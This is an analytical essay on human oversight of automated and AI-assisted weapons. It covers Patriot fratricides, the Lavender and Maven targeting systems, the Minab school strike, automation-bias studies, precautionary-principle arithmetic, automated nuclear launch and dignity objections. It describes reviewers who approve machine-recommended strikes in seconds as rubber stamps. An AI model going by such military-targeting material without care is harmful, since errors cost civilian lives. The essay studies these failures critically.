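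Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch. They told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing even with the system in automatic mode. Some days later, radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens. Hawley writes that the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The extra human step caused the launch because the officer either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot.

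An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them. In an earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), he traced the accidents to decisions made years before. Tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the training courses did not include this warning. The Army also put inexperienced people in key posts and drilled them in routines. The same Army board concluded that the Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

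The automation also saved lives. The Defense Science Board (2005) judged that Patriots had certainly or probably stopped all nine ballistic missiles they engaged. It recommended more operator oversight and control but did not propose removing the automation. Hawley likewise accepts near-autonomous operation against a mass missile attack, which would overwhelm people. He objects to counting a crew as a safeguard when it cannot act as one, and calls an automated system with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

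### Approving targets in Gaza

Software that recommends targets has greatly increased the number people must approve. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that one system had produced 100 targets a day in Gaza during the 2021 fighting, whereas the army had previously produced about 50 a year.

According to +972's 2024 investigation, the Lavender system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to make sure the person was a man, and described his role as a rubber stamp. Twenty seconds may be enough to notice that a target is a woman, but not to work out why the software marked a particular man. Officers said the army had approved wide use of the list despite the errors found in the sample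 check mentioned earlier.

The Israeli military denied that it used an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true if the written procedure required an examination that some units skipped. The officers were anonymous, and the military has not published records of how long reviews took or how often analysts rejected a name. The 20-second figure is therefore best read as one officer's account of his own practice, not as an average.

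### Approving targets in Iran

The United States used such software on a larger scale in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Palantir's Maven Smart System combined intelligence from hundreds of sources and recommended targets, with Anthropic's Claude as an added reasoning layer. Brian Hudson writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that Maven supported almost all the strikes.

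Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, insisted that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when, and said that AI could reduce work that had taken hours or days to seconds (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that isn't the time each reviewer had, because many teams work in parallel and planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war. The Pentagon has not published approval times. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, as saying that the time operators have to review a target is "exceedingly small". In September, witnesses similarly warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

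The worst known error came on the first day, when missiles struck a girls' elementary school in the southern town of Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while other reports range from 150 to 175 dead. ProPublica reports that President Trump blamed Iran, but US officials later confirmed to several news organisations that American forces were involved. The White House's position is that all the targets struck in the campaign were legitimate, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

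The Pentagon has not released its investigation, and accounts of it differ in emphasis. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report in which officials blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Satellite images showed new walls and a new, separate entrance at the school, which stood on a military site, and public information also identified it as a school. But a reviewer with only the outdated file would have had little reason to doubt that the whole area was military.

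The human and AI failures compounded each other, so neither explains the outcome alone. People had let the file go out of date, software helped turn old files into strikes at great speed, and a reviewer looking at the same file could only confirm what it said. More time would not have helped that reviewer without a newer image. The Decoder reports that the military also missed a note saying the site was a school, and that the procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target is optional.

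Mistakes like this can happen without AI. Crootof (2026) compares Minab with the Kabul strike and the 2015 attack on a hospital in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that merely copies existing practice can speed up such errors.

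Software can also increase the number of opportunities for human error. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria, when Maven correctly detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. Shabibi also found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven was introduced there in December 2017. This does not prove that Maven was the cause, because the US had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia that year.

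### When the pair does worse than the machine

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone but scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations where the AI was better.

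One explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore advice about it. The experiments mostly tested ordinary office, medical and laboratory tasks with AI that is now old. As models improve, they will outperform people at more tasks, so the third result may apply more often. But without published error rates, we can't conclude that targeting is one of those tasks.

A person can make decisions worse even without automation bias. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) models an authority that can either act on an algorithm's estimate or pass the case to someone who knows more but has different priorities. Both reason perfectly about probability, and their priorities differ only in how sure they want to be before acting.

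Suppose a government wants to strike only if a target is at least 90% likely to be a fighter, while the officer on duty is content with 60%. The algorithm's estimate is 70%, so a government acting on the algorithm alone would hold fire. The officer also has information of his own, which will move the estimate up or down. In Xu's model, handing him the case improves the outcome only if

estimate after bad news < 60% and estimate after good news > 90%

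These conditions ensure that the government would agree with whatever the officer does. If his information moves the estimate to 20%, he will hold fire, and if it moves the estimate to 95%, he will strike. The government would do the same, so he is worth having in the loop.

Now suppose his information is weaker and moves the estimate to 80% three times in four, and otherwise to 40%. In 100 such cases he orders 75 strikes, which hit 60 fighters and 15 civilians. A threshold of 90% implies that the government regards a wrongful strike as nine times as bad as a missed fighter, so by its own standard the 15 wrongful strikes are as bad as missing 135 fighters, which outweighs the 60 hit. The government would have done better to hold fire in all 100 cases, but a rule requiring a human decision prevents that.

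Better information can even make such an officer more harmful. If the algorithm's estimate is 50%, an officer who knows nothing more will hold fire, as the government wants. If a little extra information moves the officer's estimate to 65% half the time, the officer will strike in those cases.

The model assumes that the authority knows the officer's priorities, but real governments often do not. It also lets the officer order a strike that the algorithm alone would not have led to, whereas many weapon rules give the human approver only a veto. A veto cannot add wrongful strikes to those the machine would have made alone, though it can block a shot that would have saved a ship. The benefit of a veto may disappear if engineers let the machine propose weaker targets because they expect a person to filter them.

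### What makes a check work

The clearest successes involve a second source of information. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air-defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had fed a training scenario into the live computers. Officers contacted the radar and satellite warning stations directly, learned that the stations had detected nothing, and ended the alert after about six minutes. They didn't need to understand the computer's error, because they had independent evidence. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who distrusted a false alarm in 1983, had less evidence to work with.

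To prevent another strike like the one at Minab, the same principle suggests comparing each target with a recent image and a public map before anyone approves it. A machine can do much of this. According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, US Central Command has tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence. Whether this helps depends on the data the second system uses. If it uses the same outdated database as the first, it will repeat the error, and reviewers will be more confident because the two systems agree.

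Time matters mainly because it lets people use such information. The officers of 1979 could make their calls within six minutes, while the Patriot crew had one minute and a poor radio link. When people have only seconds to act, the useful decisions are the ones they make earlier about where and at what the machine may fire. If someone had limited the Patriot's criteria to the missiles Iraq was known to have, the system might never have identified the Tornado as a threat.

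Expertise only partly protects people from bad machine advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, so wrong suggestions misled even them in many cases that they could probably have judged correctly alone.

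Hawley argues that crews should train on hard cases in which the system is sometimes wrong, so that they learn when to trust it. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the two shootdowns to its courses and taught crews to question the system's classifications. It did not lengthen the training much, and similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

People also need the authority to refuse, and to know that using it won't ruin their careers. Hawley cites aircraft carriers as organisations that stay reliable in dangerous conditions. Even the most junior sailor on the flight deck may halt landings on seeing a hazard, and is expected to do so without asking a superior. The Patriot crews of 2003 worked in the opposite culture. An approver whose commander counts targets struck per day is under similar pressure, even if the written rules permit unlimited refusals.

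Finally, people need to find out when they were wrong. Lewis thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision. Without that feedback, an approver cannot learn which of the machine's recommendations to doubt.

### Telling a safeguard from a signature

A human approver is a safeguard when they have evidence the machine did not supply, time to use it, the skill to interpret it and real freedom to refuse. Most of these conditions must be present together. The reviewer of an outdated file had no independent evidence, however much time was available. An officer with 20 seconds to decide cannot use even excellent evidence. In both cases the approval records that a person took part, and perhaps identifies someone to blame, but does little to prevent the strike.

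Written procedures and refusal rates rarely show whether an army's reviewers actually check the recommendations they approve. An officer who approves 99% of them may be supervising an excellent machine or not checking at all. Airport security services insert fictitious images of weapons into the X-rays staff examine and record how many they catch. An army could do the same with its target lists, mixing in schools, clinics and its own vehicles under false labels while blocking any real strike on them. If reviewers working at wartime speed approved most of the planted targets, their approval would add very little safety.

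## Does precaution justify keeping people in charge at a higher cost?

When tests show that a machine makes fewer fatal mistakes than people, defenders of human control often reply that it might not do as well in a real war. They would accept some extra harm now to avoid a disaster that nobody can rule out. This is an appeal to the precautionary principle, but several rules go by that name, and they lead to different conclusions.

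### Three rules under one name

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces the idea partly to cases such as asbestos, where governments waited for proof that it caused lung disease and got the proof too late to prevent much of the harm.

The mildest precautionary rule is that uncertainty doesn't excuse inaction. Governments adopted it in the Rio Declaration of 1992, where it applies to serious or irreversible environmental damage and is limited to "cost-effective measures". Under this rule, an army that sends armed robots into a town at night can't dismiss the danger to civilians just because nobody has proved that the software mistakes crutches for rifles. But the rule doesn't settle whether the army should keep the robots at home, test them for another year or have a soldier approve each shot.

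Some critics call this trivial because everyone already accepts it, but the philosopher Daniel Steel replies that governments have often not acted on it. He found many cases in which they delayed until the harm was serious, whereas supposed cases of excessive caution had mostly led to no regulation or to mild, reversible steps such as a warning label on saccharin. Governments tend to delay when an influential group gains soon and the harm is uncertain or far away. Weapons fit this pattern quite well, because the army that benefits is influential and the civilians at risk often live in another country. However, making a ship's crew approve every shot during a missile attack is a far more burdensome precaution than a warning label.

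A stricter rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce the technology. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists endorsed it in 1998 at a conference at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. The rule need not demand certainty, only evidence that meets some threshold. How strict it is depends on that threshold, which the Wingspread statement doesn't specify. A manufacturer that must show its weapon is safe will test it, while one that may sell the weapon until somebody proves harm may benefit from not testing it.

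The third rule, maximin, compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, which makes it attractive when nobody knows them. As a general rule it is far too cautious. It prefers an option worth 7 or 6 to one worth 15 or 5, even if the 5 almost never happens. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable only under four conditions:

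- Nobody can estimate the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
- The feared outcomes are realistic.

His everyday example is buying insurance. The last condition keeps the rule from applying to what Hopster calls "any dreamed-up catastrophe".

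Gardiner's second condition, that decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, is the hardest for human control to meet. If human control only costs more money, a government can reasonably care little about the savings compared with the risk of a massacre. But if human control leads to more deaths, the gains it gives up are lives that would have been saved, and it is hard to care little about those.

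### When both options are dangerous

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objected that a strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option creates some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against creating risks forbids everything. Human control also creates risks. Requiring approval before an automatic gun fires may stop it from shooting down an airliner, but the wait may let a missile through. A frightened soldier may kill a farmer carrying a hoe, just as the robots in the town may.

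Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they consider only some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, and they fear unfamiliar dangers more than familiar ones that kill more people. A robot killing a child would be reported around the world, but if a soldier killed a child whom a robot would have spared, hardly anyone would blame the decision to keep robots out of the town.

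The usual answer to Sunstein is that sensible versions of the precautionary principle apply only to severe threats, and that the risks of acting and not acting are rarely equal. This works well when the choice is between a possible epidemic and a slightly more expensive pesticide. It is weaker here, because people may die whichever option a government chooses.

Steel's version deals with the problem more directly by requiring a precaution to be proportional, meaning both consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the rule that recommends it does not also forbid it, and efficient if it is the least costly of the consistent options. Steel would have a regulator set a safety target, then adopt the lowest standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice.

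If the target is that nobody should die through a wrongful decision, precaution rules out both soldiers and machines, because both will miss it. A target of at most 50 wrongful deaths in 1,000 decisions might permit soldiers but rule out a machine that could plausibly do much worse. Precaution can then lead to consistent decisions, but they depend on the choice of 50, and a different number could have led to the opposite result.

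### The price of precaution: a worked example

The following figures are invented. People make a fatal error in 10 of every 1,000 decisions, and each fatal error kills one person. A machine makes a fatal error in 6 of every 1,000 decisions under the conditions in which engineers tested it. With probability p, conditions in the field are different and the machine makes a fatal error in 100 of every 1,000.

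| Who decides | Conditions match the tests | Conditions differ | Expected deaths if p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Machine | 6 | 100 | 7.9 |

The machine's expected number of fatal errors is

6(1 − p) + 100p = 6 + 94p

The two options have equal expected deaths when 6 + 94p = 10, which makes p about 4.3%. At 2%, the machine causes about 2.1 fewer expected deaths per 1,000 decisions. Maximin still favours keeping people in charge, because their worst result is 10 deaths and the machine's is 100. Anyone who follows this precautionary rule therefore accepts about 2.1 additional expected deaths to avoid the possibility of 100.

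When p is above 4.3%, keeping people in charge needs no special principle to justify it, because it also saves lives on average. *Maximin*, an article on regulation, treats this as one of the situations in which the maximin rule is attractive, since the worst cases are bad enough and likely enough that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify eliminating them anyway.

Maximin favours people however small p becomes. It would keep them in charge even if the chance of bad conditions were one in a million, when doing so would add almost 4 expected deaths. A more moderate view gives bad scenarios extra weight but still takes account of how likely they are. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) separates dislike of unknown probabilities from what it calls risk-avoidance, which means giving more weight to worse scenarios even when their probabilities are known, and argues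 that risk-avoidance is the better basis for precaution. In the example, a risk-avoidant government that weighted the 2% chance as if it were 5% would keep people in charge, but at one in a million it would need an absurd weighting to do the same. Risk-avoidance seems much more defensible than maximin, though in the 2% case the government would still have to tell the public that it expected about two more people to die because of its choice.

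Human control can also cost money. Suppose the machine makes 10 errors in ordinary conditions, the same number as people, and human control costs an extra $1 million per 1,000 decisions. With p at 2%, human control prevents 1.8 deaths on average, at a cost of about $560,000 per death prevented. US agencies commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so human control would be cheap by comparison, and justifying it would not require an appeal to worst cases.

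Nobody can say whether p is 2% or 6% for a weapon. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes the same difficulty in deciding when to protect AI systems that might be able to suffer, where a rule that applies above a certain probability is hard to use if the probability itself is deeply uncertain. To be 95% confident from experience alone that p is below 4.3%, an army would need about 70 deployments in independent and varied conditions without one bad surprise, and it is unlikely to have that record before it has to decide.

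Steel's demand for efficiency is a reason to look for a less harmful precaution than keeping people in charge of every decision. The machine could hand decisions to people whenever conditions looked unfamiliar. If it always detected such conditions, expected deaths at p = 2% would fall to 6.1, and if it detected them half the time, to 7.0. Both figures are lower than those for using only people or only the machine. The arrangement works only if the person taking over has enough time and information, which the Patriot crews of 2003 lacked.

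### What the sum leaves out

The calculation counts 100 deaths at once the same as 100 deaths scattered across years and places. People err at different times and for different reasons, so if 100 military units each make 1,000 decisions, human errors should total close to 1,000. If the same software decides for all 100 units in the same conditions, the total will be near either 600 or 10,000. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) explain in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that independent errors average out, but linked errors can produce a single event that outweighs all the others.

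A burst of wrongful killings can destroy a community, provoke retaliation or widen a war, and a sum of those killings does not include the deaths that follow. This is a good reason to weight the bad scenario more heavily for weapons that share software, even though a death is no worse for the victim when many others die too.

It also matters whether anyone can reverse the choice. Suppose 1,000 decisions arise every year for ten years and p is 2%. Suppose also that one year of either testing or use shows whether the machine can cope with the conditions, which is a generous assumption.

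| Policy | Expected deaths over ten years |
|---|---|
| Keep people throughout | 100 |
| Commit to the machine permanently now | 78.8 |
| Keep people for a year while testing, then choose | 64.7 |
| Use the machine now, and return to people if it fails | 62.6 |

Waiting a year saves about 14 lives compared with committing permanently to the machine. This supports the advice in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that regulators facing irreversible harm should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. But if the army can switch back to people, starting with the machine is slightly better than waiting. Delay is valuable when the choice is hard to undo and somebody uses the time to learn. If the machine was sound all along, four more people die for each year of waiting.

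Waiting for a person to decide each case can also cause deaths. If it causes 2 more deaths per 1,000, the break-even value of p rises from 4.3% to 6.4%. For a ship under missile attack, it could rise much further. People may also make more errors when conditions change, since smoke and rubble confuse them too. If they made 30 errors in such conditions instead of 10, the break-even value would be 5.4%.

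Some of the uncertainty is moral. The philosopher David Resnik calls uncertainty about how to measure and compare values "axiological", to distinguish it from a lack of scientific evidence. It may be wrong in itself for a machine to choose whom to kill, for instance because this violates the victim's dignity. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that it is wrong, and 500 of the 1,000 decisions end in a killing. At p = 2%, the machine's advantage disappears if the wrong in each killing would count for at least 4% of a death.

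A small moral doubt can therefore outweigh a better safety record. But nobody knows how many deaths this kind of wrong is equivalent to, and the same method would also have to count the opposite doubt, that it is gravely wrong to let people die so that a human can keep making the decisions. Moral uncertainty is a reason to hesitate before adopting the machine, but we can't reliably weigh it against the lives the machine would save.

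### Banning the weapons in advance

Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) used the precautionary principle, as stated in the Rio Declaration, to argue for a treaty against the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. It argued that the threat is serious, and that it is irreversible because armies would be reluctant to give up weapons they had invested in. It considered the science uncertain because no one has proved whether better technology would solve the problems. It also argued that a treaty is a cost-effective precaution, because negotiating one costs little compared with the harm it might prevent.

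The legal basis for precaution here is fairly thin. Human Rights Watch calls precaution a principle of international law, but *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it more narrowly, as generally considered a principle of international environmental law. Human Rights Watch accepts that the Rio Declaration is about the environment but says states can adapt the idea. Its case for a ban is therefore an argument by analogy and has to succeed on its merits.

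The precautionary argument is weakest in accounting for what countries would give up. Negotiating a treaty costs little, but a country that gives up a useful weapon may be harder to defend. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* stresses this risk for Ukraine, Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments depend on military strength to protect their citizens' rights. It argues that anyone who asks them to forgo a major advantage must give a reason as weighty as national defence. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) also considers soldiers' safety, citing the philosopher Bradley Strawser's principle that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary lethal risk.

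Human Rights Watch answers that remotely operated drones already keep soldiers at a distance, and that simpler automatic systems can stop incoming missiles. The first point is convincing as long as the radio link works. If the enemy jams the link, an army may have to choose between using an autonomous weapon and sending soldiers.

*Burden of Proof* argues that supporters of autonomous weapons must show, through realistic tests, that each design can comply with the law of armed conflict. Supporters of a ban must justify their other objections, and cannot assume that every possible design would break the law. The paper's counterexample to that assumption is an unmanned fighter that attacks enemy aircraft in airspace closed to civilian traffic. A crew in a modern fighter can't surrender except by bailing out, so the zone would contain no aircraft that the law protects from attack.

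Human Rights Watch had already replied to examples of this kind by comparing them to the defense of cluster munitions. Defenders of those weapons used to describe a strike on a lone military target in an empty desert, but armies used them in populated areas, in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that armies will respect limits on where they may use a weapon. A ban can fail too, especially against governments and armed groups that already ignore the law. Human Rights Watch expects a total ban to be easier to enforce than rules about place and purpose, and to create a stigma that influences even states outside the treaty.

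The claim that the harm would be irreversible is also questionable. A writer for E-International Relations argues that states don't need a pre-emptive ban because they can restrain a weapon after armies have used it, as they did with chemical weapons. That example fits the argument poorly, because many states had already accepted a ban in 1899 on projectiles designed solely to spread harmful gases. Armies still used gas on a large scale in the First World War, and the convention that abolished the stockpiles only opened for signature in 1993. States also banned blinding laser weapons in advance, through a CCW protocol. An early ban may therefore fail, and states can still impose control later, but people may die for decades before they do.

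Another drawback of a ban on development is that engineers could not build and test autonomous weapons to find out whether they would bring moral gains, such as fewer crimes by soldiers. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* argues that supporters of a ban mostly ignore these possible gains. Placing the burden of proof on manufacturers would instead encourage them to collect evidence.

States could instead prohibit use while allowing tests. Human Rights Watch fears that governments would then be too tempted to use what they had built. The disagreement is partly about whether governments would abandon an expensive weapon after bad results. It is hard to be optimistic, since Human Rights Watch knew of no case of a state stopping development of a weapon because it failed a legal review. Even so, precaution supports keeping autonomous weapons out of populated areas much more clearly than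 it supports banning the unmanned fighter, which threatens few civilians and could be valuable for defence.

### Nuclear launch

A decision to launch nuclear weapons fits Gardiner's conditions better than any other. Nobody can estimate the probability of a false launch with much confidence, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and several false alarms show that the danger is realistic. A country that can retaliate after an attack, for example from submarines, also gains little by letting a computer launch a few minutes sooner.

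Nuclear war is also a clear case of what Taleb and colleagues call ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. They would let precaution decide only in such cases. Even a small risk of ruin adds up when repeated, and someone who takes a one-in-10,000 risk 10,000 times has a 63% chance of ruin. They add that the harm is effectively infinite, so no benefit can balance even a tiny chance of it. But people can start a nuclear war too, so this argument would rule out both human and automatic launch, which is Sunstein's objection to precaution. Choosing between them still requires asking which makes a catastrophe less likely.

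The false alarm of 26 September 1983 is the best-known evidence for human control. A Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, concluded that the computer was wrong and did not pass the warning up the chain of command. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) notes that the Soviet leadership might have ordered immediate retaliation if he had. An automatic system that relied on the warning alone would have launched a retaliatory strike.

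The Petrov case suggests that a human step gives a false alarm one more chance to be caught before anything irreversible happens, but it doesn't prove that people are reliable. Another officer in Petrov's place might have reported the alarm as an attack, and officers who trust their computers more may be more likely to do so. People also contributed to the other Soviet scare of that year. Soviet officials had built a program to estimate the risk of an American first strike, but fed it mainly data that confirmed their suspicions, which helped lead them to put nuclear forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

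Even Dead Hand, the Soviet Union's semi-automatic nuclear launch system, left the decision to launch to a person. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to check for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could no longer communicate with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States committed in 2022 to keeping people in the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Chinese and American presidents affirmed the same principle in November 2024. Schwartz and Horowitz do not include Russia among the states with such commitments. Countries with missile submarines give up little by making these promises, which makes the promises an efficient precaution in Steel's sense. But the promises are hard to verify, because outsiders cannot inspect the software that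 connects a warning system to a launcher.

Two arguments support automating the launch decision. One is that faster and stealthier weapons leave too little time for a human response. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might therefore need an automated system to guarantee retaliation and so deter a first strike. The other comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the opponent has to. Similarly, a leader who hands the launch decision to a computer makes a threat that is harder to dismiss as a bluff.

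Schwartz and Horowitz tested the second argument with surveys about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the story, Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his forces with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version he would make the final decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically.

Among 800 members of the British public, the automated threat raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points compared with the human one, and the perceived chance of an accidental launch by about 13 points. In a second survey, about 1,060 people again found the automated threat more credible but showed no clear difference in willingness to defy it. In a third, 117 Members of Parliament thought the two threats about equally credible, at close to 40%, and saw no clear difference in the risk of accidents. Yet they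 were about 9 points less likely to support defying the automated one. The researchers suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome.

The surveys give some support to the claim that automated threats work, though answering a questionnaire is very different from deciding in a crisis. They give only weak support for building such a system. In the surveys' scenario, the invader benefits, and the "effective" result is that an ally goes undefended. If rivals copied the system, each would lose much of its advantage while the risks of accident added up. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automation.

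The argument from deterrence would also need evidence that is very hard to get. Suppose an automated threat cut the yearly chance of a deliberate nuclear attack from 10 in 10,000 to 8 in 10,000. The system would reduce the overall danger only if it caused fewer than two false launches per 10,000 years on average. Establishing that from experience alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 15,000 years of operation without a false launch. Because the possible gain is so small and cannot be confirmed, precaution justifies keeping people in charge of nuclear launch even if that makes the decision considerably slower.

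### Why driving is different

A car crash is a local harm. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty* argues that the precautionary principle doesn't forbid crossing a road, except perhaps blindfolded, because being run over is very bad but not a catastrophe. Automated driving also fails Gardiner's first two conditions. Companies and regulators can estimate the risks from a long record of crashes, although fatal ones are still too rare to compare. And safer cars would save lives, which is not a minor benefit.

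The choice is also fairly easy to reverse, because a company can recall its cars or stop the service. A city can therefore start with driverless cars and return to human drivers if the cars fail, which was the best policy in the ten-year example. Insisting on human drivers until somebody proves that driverless cars kill fewer people could mean years of avoidable deaths, because the proof requires so many miles of driving.

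Consent adds little to the case for keeping human drivers. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, base the case for mandatory precaution on risks that people impose on others without their agreement. Playing Russian roulette with someone else's head is unacceptable even if the chance of killing them is tiny. But pedestrians have not agreed to share the street with robotaxis or with tired or drunk drivers, and forbidding every risk imposed without consent would rule out driving altogether.

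Precaution is still useful on the roads, because one software fault can affect every car in a fleet. But a company could take precautions without keeping human drivers. It could install each update in a tenth of its cars and watch them for a few weeks before updating the rest, so that a bad update would endanger far fewer people.

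## Is there a wrong in machine killing that accuracy cannot remove?

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would still object to them even if years of experience showed that the machines killed the wrong person less often than soldiers did. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) explains that their concern about human dignity is with the process by which a machine comes to kill someone, so it would remain even if the machine made no errors.

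Campaigners also have a tactical reason to rely on such objections. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, warn that if a campaign argues that machines can't tell civilians from combatants, better technology could defeat it. That argument also suggests that attacking combatants with autonomous weapons is fine as long as civilians are unharmed. Rosert and Sauer would prefer to rely on the principle that only humans should make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield.

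A test case helps to show how strong each objection is. An army again sends robots into a town at night, but their software is now excellent. If soldiers fight for the town, they will kill 500 enemy fighters and 100 civilians. The robots will kill 500 fighters and 50 civilians. These figures are invented, but in this example everyone accepts them and the army has no third option. An objection forbids delegation outright if it still rules out the robots however many civilians they would spare. If it gives way when they would spare 50 civilians, or 90, it only requires that the robots spare enough civilians to justify using them.

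### Must someone weigh each life?

Heyns (2017), a South African lawyer who had been the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, set out the dignity objection in *Autonomous Weapons in Armed Conflict and the Right to a Dignified Life*. It rests on three premises:

- Killing someone is arbitrary, and so violates the right to life, unless a person has deliberated about whether force is necessary in that case.
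- Machines cannot deliberate in this sense, because they do not understand what a life is worth.
- The people who program or activate an autonomous weapon decide in advance and in the abstract, without the full picture of the situation in which it will fire.

If all three are true, it is wrong for a robot to shoot a fighter even when the law would have let a soldier shoot the same fighter. Heyns thought the deeper value at stake was dignity, which entitles people to be taken seriously as separate and irreplaceable individuals.

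Heyns drew partly on the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argued in 2012 that the law of war presupposes human judgement because its rules need interpretation. For example, a civilian who joins in the fighting becomes a lawful target only if the civilian's actions cross a threshold of harm, cause that harm directly and are meant to help one side against the other. Asaro thought that justice requires a person to consider the evidence and the alternative interpretations. Heyns took from him the point that people have no authority to kill without applying their minds, so they cannot delegate such an authority to a machine.

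Heyns also made two legal comparisons. Human rights lawyers widely reject mandatory death sentences, because a legislature that fixes the penalty in advance stops the judge from considering the individual. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down, partly because shooting it down would violate the passengers' dignity, even if it saved people on the ground.

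Neither comparison transfers well to combat. A judge has the defendant in custody, plenty of time and the option of a prison sentence, while a soldier facing a raised rifle has none of these. The German court accepted that the state could shoot down an aircraft carrying only the attackers without violating their dignity, because they were responsible for the danger. Enemy fighters are more like the attackers than the passengers. The judgment shows that a legal system can refuse to trade dignity for lives, but it protected the dignity of innocent people.

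Human Rights Watch argues that a killing respects dignity only if whoever carries it out understands the value of a life and the significance of its loss. Robots lack this understanding and the compassion that makes most people reluctant to kill. Their developers reduce potential victims to data points long before anyone has to decide whether to shoot. The organisation therefore wants a treaty banning all autonomous weapons that target people and any that operate without meaningful human control. This treaty would forbid the robots in the test case, no matter how many civilians they would spare.

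### Is a missile more dignified?

Soldiers already kill people without considering them as individuals. An artillery crew that shells a trench, for example, does not know who is in it. In *Autonomous weapon systems*, a post on the ICRC's blog, the philosopher and Swiss diplomat Pop (2018) argues that if dignity comes from people's ability to make their own choices, every weapon that kills them against their will violates it. Pop could find no satisfactory explanation of why autonomous weapons are worse in this respect than missiles or air strikes.

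Soldiers who can see their targets don't necessarily show them more respect. According to an article in Defense One (2015), very few think about the moral worth of their adversaries. At most, soldiers consider whether the target is legal, and some act out of hatred. The law does not require more of them. As Heyns acknowledged, commanders may target categories of people without identifying individuals who pose an immediate threat.

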